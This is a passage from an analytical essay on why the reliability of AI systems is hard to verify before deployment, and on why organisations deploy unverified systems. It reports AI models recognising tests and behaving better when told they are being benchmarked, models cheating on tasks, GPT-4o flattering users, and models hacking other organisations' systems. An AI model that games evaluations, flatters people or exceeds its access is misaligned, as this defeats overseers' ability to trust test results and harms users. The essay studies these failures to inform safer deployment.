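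The software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars in ordinary traffic is already deployment. Strigini, replying to earlier criticism in the same exchange, defended the basic result and added that nobody builds a car without taking many other precautions. He thinks it is better to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence people already had, and he concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

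### Why AI makes the evidence weaker

The 3/p bound holds only if the trials resemble actual use and the deployed system is the same one that was tested. Both conditions are harder to meet with AI than with the flight software that worried NASA.

Small changes in a task can alter how an AI system performs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks. They ran each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

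Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again under the same conditions. Most coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the request was reworded. The study's overall reliability score combined consistency, robustness to such changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. Over two years, accuracy improved greatly but this score rose only slightly, with moderate progress on customer service tasks and almost none on general tasks. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

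Rabanser and colleagues left safety violations out of the overall score because an average would hide rare, severe failures. Their tests were far too small to find such failures. Five runs of 165 tasks make 825 trials, so even a perfect result would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 275. A tester also learns less from repeating a task than from trying a new one.

Two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of real work, as the researchers acknowledge. Newer models have since come out, but they still do worse at real work than their test scores would suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

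OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic through deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to situations from recent real use. The company has extended the method to agents with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's abilities and risks, includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated internal coding work. This improves testing, but it needs records of similar use, which hardly exist for a job that no AI system has done before. Sample size also limits what the method can show. In a related study, OpenAI sampled about 100,000 public conversations. If a model handled that many without a failure, the result would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 33,000. That limit may be low enough for a chatbot but not for a reactor.

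Frequent updates cause a different problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair could make a program worse by an unlimited amount. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. AI developers rarely keep a model unchanged for long enough. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June and had released versions 5.1 and 5.2 by mid-November. At 1,000 trials a day, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000,000 would have taken eight years. Some evidence about an old version presumably applies to a new one, but nobody has a good way to tell how much.

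Running many copies of one model speeds up testing, but less than it seems to. If one copy fails in a rare situation, the others probably will too, so testing 1,000 copies that never encounter that situation provides no more evidence about it than testing one. Even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini cited experiments in which combining such programs improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently. An organisation that uses one AI model to check another should expect a similar shortfall, especially if both are versions of the same model.

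Shared flaws also affect when the harm happens. If 1,000 copies of a system each fail once in 1,000 days, there is an average of one failure a day. Independent failures will be spread out, so the organisation can deal with them one at a time. But if the failures share a trigger, there may be none for nearly three years and then every copy may fail on the same day.

### Models that recognise tests

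A flight computer doesn't change its behaviour because a flight is a test, but some AI models recognise tests. If they behave differently as a result, three million perfect trials show only how they behave when they think someone is testing them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This can happen even when a model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

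In Anthropic's automated audits, investigators looked for signs of test awareness using tools that partly reveal what a model is representing internally, and a separate judge scored each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems right. If the awareness affected only how the model worded a report, the audits are still useful, but if it stopped the model from doing something harmful, they may be badly misleading.

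A model's written remarks about being tested are an even less certain guide. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or noticed just as many and mentioned fewer.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas the worry is that models will behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of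 the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The models seem to have been responding to what they thought the testers wanted to see.

In a small experiment, an Anthropic model showed the more worrying pattern of behaving better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models an exercise that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post on how models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested.

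The two results may be compatible, because the line given to Fable 5.2 hinted at what the benchmark measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that this kind of information matters. The second experiment took only a couple of days and used one exercise for this comparison, and its author describes it as tentative. Still, testers can't draw a general rule for correcting their results from the two studies, because one suggests that tests make models look worse than they are and the other that tests can make a model look better. Anthropic's pre-release audits missed the problems behind its hacking incidents, and the company has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

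### Learning on the job

An organisation can learn some of what it needs to know after deployment. It can begin with a few low-risk tasks, keep people ready to take over, monitor the results, and expand only when they are good. Because the inputs are real, there is no test for the model to detect. Kalra and Paddock recommended something similar for driverless cars, with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum reliability scores for moving an agent from a pilot to full use, with stricter requirements for agents that work unsupervised.

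This is a good answer for most jobs. Programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes, because a person normally reviews the code before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. The first grid operator could have kept the human veto through several winters and handed over one district at a time.

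Human review can greatly reduce the harm a system does. If the system fails once in 10,000 decisions and a reviewer catches 99 of every 100 failures, only one decision in 1,000,000 does harm. But the organisation then needs evidence that the reviewer is this reliable. By the same 3/p rule, showing that the reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 100 failures requires about 300 failures, all of them caught. At one failure in 10,000 decisions, those 300 would take about 3,000,000 decisions to appear, as many as it would take to show that the system alone fails less than once in 1,000,000. The organisation can save time by planting errors for the reviewer to find, provided they resemble real ones.

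The deeper limitation is that much of the evidence from real use consists of failures. Kalra and Paddock's more precise estimate, which takes 8.8 billion miles of driving, requires about 96 deaths. A country might reasonably accept those deaths, since human drivers would kill about as many people over the same distance. No one could accept such a test for a job in which a single failure is a catastrophe, such as arming nuclear warheads.

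Gradual deployment also reveals little about systems that matter only in emergencies. The system that shuts down a nuclear reactor acts only when something else has gone wrong, so years of normal operation may barely test it. Having a person ready to take over doesn't work in jobs where the harm is done before anyone can react. Monitoring helps only if a warning arrives in time and somebody acts on it, which did not happen with the June alert at OpenAI. Expanding from ten copies to 10,000 won't reveal a flaw they all share if nothing has triggered it yet.

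Sometimes the organisation can avoid relying on the AI system for the part of the job that must not fail. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) advised engineers to favour designs that make evidence easier to collect, and noted that a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code. A grid operator could have a small, fixed program block any order from the AI system that would overload a line. Engineers could test that program far more thoroughly than the AI system. They could perhaps also prove it correct, although the proof would cover only their description of the grid, which could be wrong. This approach works only where someone can state in advance what the system must never do, which is easier for power lines than for military advice.

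Where no such barrier is possible, Littlewood and Strigini saw few honest options. An organisation can deploy the system and admit that its confidence is limited, or not deploy it. It can also set a looser safety requirement for the system's early life, but they argued that this is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should disguise it by overstating what the technical evidence can prove.

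## Why do organisations deploy systems they have not verified?

An organisation that lacks evidence about a system can usually wait and collect it. But waiting costs money and may let a rival deploy first, and the people in charge often believe the system is fine. Several models and case histories show how sensible people can deploy a system nobody has properly tested.

### Competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

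A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care which of them succeeds, and at e = 1, the maximum, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all of them have chosen the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, because the winning system works with probability s and the team gains e if that success is its own. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The team stops cutting when the gain, εse/μ, equals the cost, ε/n, which gives:

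s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and with a lead of Δ over the runner-up it can choose s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, which makes the largest possible capability gap twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

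| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them usually raises the risk. More surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to respond. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, however, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If skill matters little and enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only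 their own.

The model doesn't specify what the disaster is. The skipped precautions could be winter trials or a search for hidden goals, so a race could produce either of the two blackouts. The model also leaves out regulators and customers, and it assumes that precautions always slow teams down. Within those limits, it shows that teams can skip precautions without being careless. Every team understands the risk and would suffer from the disaster, but accepts some chance of it.

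People who favour racing often have something like a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with two countries that each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong, because racing makes catastrophes such as a preventive war more likely for the winner too, and winning may not bring the power to dominate others. They add that a country can influence whether its rival races.

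The point about catastrophes may not be enough to stop teams from cutting safety, since teams in the race model do so even though they already count a disaster as the worst outcome. The point about domination may help more. If teams come to see losing the race as less terrible than they feared, e falls and they are less tempted to cut corners.

### Independent judgements

Suppose ten organisations with no rivalry between them could each deploy the same dangerous system. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one deploys the system is about 65%.

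Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N organisations independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding to deploy, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The most optimistic organisation decides what happens, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high even if nobody is biased or selfish. A similar problem affects auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

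Talking can help, but people often still disagree after sharing all the facts. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a correction that an organisation can make alone. Before acting, it asks what it should believe if everyone else in its position had decided against. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but one of four should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise stresses that sufficiently rational agents would allow for the curse, so it is not an inherent flaw in collective action. AI companies could try this correction using a rough count of the rivals able to release something similar, although in a race each might suspect that the others weren't doing the same.

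Holding back also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their advice to conform.

The 65% figure holds only if one bad deployment is enough to cause the harm and the organisations' errors are independent. One deployment may be enough if it releases a model that helps people make biological weapons. But if one of ten grid operators wrongly trusts its system, only that operator's region loses power. If all ten organisations rely on the same tests, their errors are not independent. The chance that any of them makes the mistake falls back toward 10%, but when the tests miss a flaw, all ten deploy.

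### Costs that fall on outsiders

A company may also judge the danger accurately but still launch too early because others would bear most of the harm. Suppose a company has built an AI system to dispatch ambulances. Each month of delay costs the company $10 million in profit and the public another $10 million in benefits. The chance of a serious accident is 20%, and every three months of testing halves it. An accident would do $2 billion of harm, of which the company would pay $200 million.

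| Extra testing | Accident risk | Company saves | Company loses | Society saves | Society loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | 20% to 10% | $20 million | $30 million | $200 million | $60 million |
| Months 4–6 | 10% to 5% | $10 million | $30 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| Months 7–9 | 5% to 2.5% | $5 million | $30 million | $50 million | $60 million |

The savings are reductions in expected harm, and society's figures include the company's. The company does best by launching today, while society would do best if the company tested for six months. A rival about to launch would widen the gap, because the company would lose more by waiting.

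Making the company pay for the whole $2 billion would remove its reason to launch today. In this example, though, it would then test for too long, nine months, because it would ignore the benefits the public was missing. A catastrophe could also do far more damage than any developer could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for catastrophic harms.

### Getting used to warnings

Real organisations can lose track of the risk they are taking while following their own procedures. These models leave this out because they represent an organisation as a single decision-maker that knows roughly what the risk is.

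The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one such case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They analysed the damage, decided that the ring had enough safety margin, and kept flying. They found more damage after later flights. Engineers and managers reviewed it through the proper channels and gradually came to accept more of it. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

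Freezing weather was forecast for Challenger's last launch, in January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The boosters from that flight had come back with some of the worst damage, but boosters from a warm flight had been damaged too, so the engineers could not prove that cold was to blame. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred and withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

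NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one. By the 3/p rule, that record could rule out only a loss rate above about one in eight, and none of those launches had been in such cold. NASA made the same mistake as the first grid operator. It should have required evidence that the launch was safe, but flying had become so normal that the engineers had to show it was unsafe.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a more general drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers try to save money and staff try to save effort, and both pressures push everyday work toward the point where accidents happen. People may not know where that point is until they have passed it. Lemieux and Abouzeid count this research tradition among the three that best match the AI incidents of 2026, but they do not claim to have shown that it explains them.

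An organisation that uses AI can get closer to an accident without relaxing any safeguards, because the same permissions become more dangerous as models become more capable. AISI found this with internet access.

Adoption targets can speed up the drift. If an organisation judges managers by how many of their staff use AI, or how many tasks they have automated, a manager gets credit for every deployment but none for discovering that a system is unfit for the job. The numbers rise even if the work gets worse. Armed forces have adoption targets too, and their mistakes could be much more serious.

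### A launch that OpenAI reversed

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model too eager to please. As well as flattering people, the model reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

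The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of the testers' impressions. It launched the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

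Misalignment and the deployment decision both look like causes on the but-for questions. The model had a tendency that OpenAI's published guidelines discourage, and a reasonable test for it would probably have stopped the launch. The launch process also had a more general gap, because the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. The company has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative.

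As with Challenger, experienced people had a worry that they couldn't quantify, and decision-makers trusted reassuring numbers instead. OpenAI's mistake was far easier to undo. Its account doesn't mention pressure from competitors, but this is only weak evidence that there was none, because a company explaining a mistake has little reason to bring it up.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies are more open about competition in their safety policies. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective",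 presumably than the rival's. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would develop the framework further, but in September its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 announcement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this included a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

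Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in early December 2026, makes delay depend on how the company compares with its competitors. The commitments apply to models that could, for instance, replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor merely has one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

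None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, even though this situation appears particularly dangerous in the race model. However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument is reasonable for harms that depend on the most dangerous model available. If people can already get help with building a weapon from one company's model, a second model with the same flaw may add little risk. The argument is much weaker for malfunctions, because an unreliable system endangers a hospital's patients no matter how many other hospitals use one. If OpenAI strictly applied its condition about overall risk, it could not relax its standards in such a case.

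### Slowing down anyway

Companies have sometimes slowed down without an agreement that their rivals would do the same. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Its reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The new monitoring alone was using about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

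In September, OpenAI's chief scientist went further, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). Lemieux and Abouzeid quote a very similar statement from OpenAI itself. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that Pachocki's essay appeared three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

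The timing doesn't make Pachocki insincere, since the essay was about future scaling and OpenAI had strengthened Astra's safeguards before releasing it. The essay itself contains a more revealing tension, because Pachocki does not suggest that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, yet explains that OpenAI is working toward self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk. Pachocki's proposed remedies are also collective, including shared safety standards that outside auditors or governments would enforce.

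Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks people who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, precautions can help a company win, which the race model rules out.

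On November 30, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks to develop new protections, and Amodei could extend the delay in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is some evidence that investors don't always punish caution, though the rise could have many causes and six weeks is a short delay. Amodei also wants legislation to control the pace of AI, which suggests he has limited faith in competition alone.

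### Do critical fields adopt AI slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to doubt that hasty deployment will be common in fields where mistakes are dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the use of AI in the wider economy. Methods can improve quickly, but people and institutions take much longer to change how they work. Adoption is slower still in those dangerous fields, because organisations there face regulation, liability and damage to their reputations. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect races to differ between industries, and would leave each industry's regulators to deal with the race in that industry.

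To explain why critical fields are wary of complex models, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool performed well in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Medicine is among the most heavily regulated fields, yet hospitals were already using the tool when outsiders discovered how badly it performed. Regulation may slow adoption on average and still let a particular unverified system through.

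Evidence from 2026 suggests that adoption is fastest where these checks are weakest. OpenAI reported, according to The Next Web, that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Inside an AI company, such uses don't need approval from a hospital board or grid regulator, and no outside customer can refuse them. Yet they can be high-stakes. Anthropic's policy identifies AI companies as the most likely place, in the near term, for systems with sensitive access to do damage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

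AI can also enter a sensitive field without an institution there choosing to adopt it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. A clinic might spend years getting an AI counsellor approved, but its patients could use ChatGPT in the meantime, and one update from OpenAI could change the advice they all received.

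Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about power grids and operating theatres, where an organisation usually needs outside permission before handing over control. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also support their view that companies respond to more than the pressure to go faster. But both companies slowed down after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents were small enough to leave the companies time to change course, which they might not have if the first serious failure were a catastrophe.

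## What do past automation accidents show?

Organisations were using poorly tested machines for dangerous jobs long before modern AI. Investigators of some of the resulting accidents obtained internal emails, test records and engineering documents, which often show who knew about a problem and when. Five well-documented cases involve a radiation machine, a stock-trading program, a missile battery, an airliner and a welfare scheme.

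### Old software in new systems

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. It could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. If the target wasn't in place, the strong beam could hit the patient directly. Earlier models had separate hardware, called interlocks, to prevent this. AECL left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it reused from the earlier models.

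Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced two of the overdoses to a timing error. An operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam used for X-rays without the target in place. It then displayed "Malfunction 54", which meant nothing to the operator. Similar messages appeared many times a day, and operators could usually resume treatment by pressing one key.

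AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the machine left out software errors, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The US Food and Drug Administration required AECL only to notify it that the machine was substantially equivalent to products already on sale. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault, guessed that a switch was to blame, and claimed that its new design reduced the hazard by a factor of at least 100,000. Four more overdoses followed, including one at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, where AECL had already modified the machine, according to Leveson and Turner.

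It is unclear what pressure AECL was under. There was no official investigation, and Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that only partial information is available about how the company developed and managed the software.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, also had trouble with old code. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on August 1. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had approved the programme only four weeks before it was due to start. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the technical failure in detail but does not attribute it to this deadline.

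Knight's new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. The company had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, without retesting the function. In 2012, a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly while the eighth ran Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping.

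Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

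Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, as a new rule required. According to the SEC, Knight mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the real market. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

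### Relying on people to catch the error

In 2003, American and allied forces in Iraq used Patriot batteries to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none caused damage. But Patriots also fired at friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as incoming missiles. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy system.

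The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the missile defence a "substantial success" but thought the way the Patriot operated was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The batteries operated largely automatically, and the army had trained their operators to trust the software. This makes sense under heavy missile attack, when people have little time to decide. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while there were only nine missiles to engage.

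Two mistaken attacks in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. But the Patriots engaged so few missiles that these mistakes made up two of the eleven engagements, or 18%. If they had engaged 1,000 missiles during the same number of flights, two mistakes would have been only about 0.2% of engagements. Whether it is reasonable to let the system fire almost automatically may therefore depend on how many missiles it faces relative to the number of friendly flights.

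By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in 20,000 would have taken about 60,000 sorties without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the campaign. But the armed forces already knew about one cause of the errors. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The coalition felt pressure to rely on the Patriot largely because it worried that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads.

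Boeing also relied on pilots to correct an automated system, but did not tell them that the system existed. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position affected the plane's stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

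The fullest account of the decisions behind MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own records.

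MCAS could originally move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a version that could move it by 2.5 degrees and worked at lower speeds. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who did not know about the stronger version agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether the approval and the request were coordinated.

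Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots.

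The FAA certified the plane in March 2017, after delegating 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. Some Boeing employees were authorised to represent the FAA in this work. At least four of them knew about the simulator result, and the committee's staff found no sign that any had reported it. In 2015, one of the authorised employees had asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS.

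Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because presenting it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

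After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### A system that did what its owners asked

Australia's Department of Human Services used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme had no faulty sensor or missing line of code. It compared recipients' reported income with tax records and relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly across a period.

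Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. The calculation spreads the earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so it shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when the person was out of work. The department then demands money the person does not owe. Before Robodebt, officials usually checked a mismatch themselves, for example by contacting the employer, but under the scheme recipients had to show that the calculation was wrong.

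In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. There is no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time, but officials raised the possible need for new legislation several times in early 2015. In February, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possible need.

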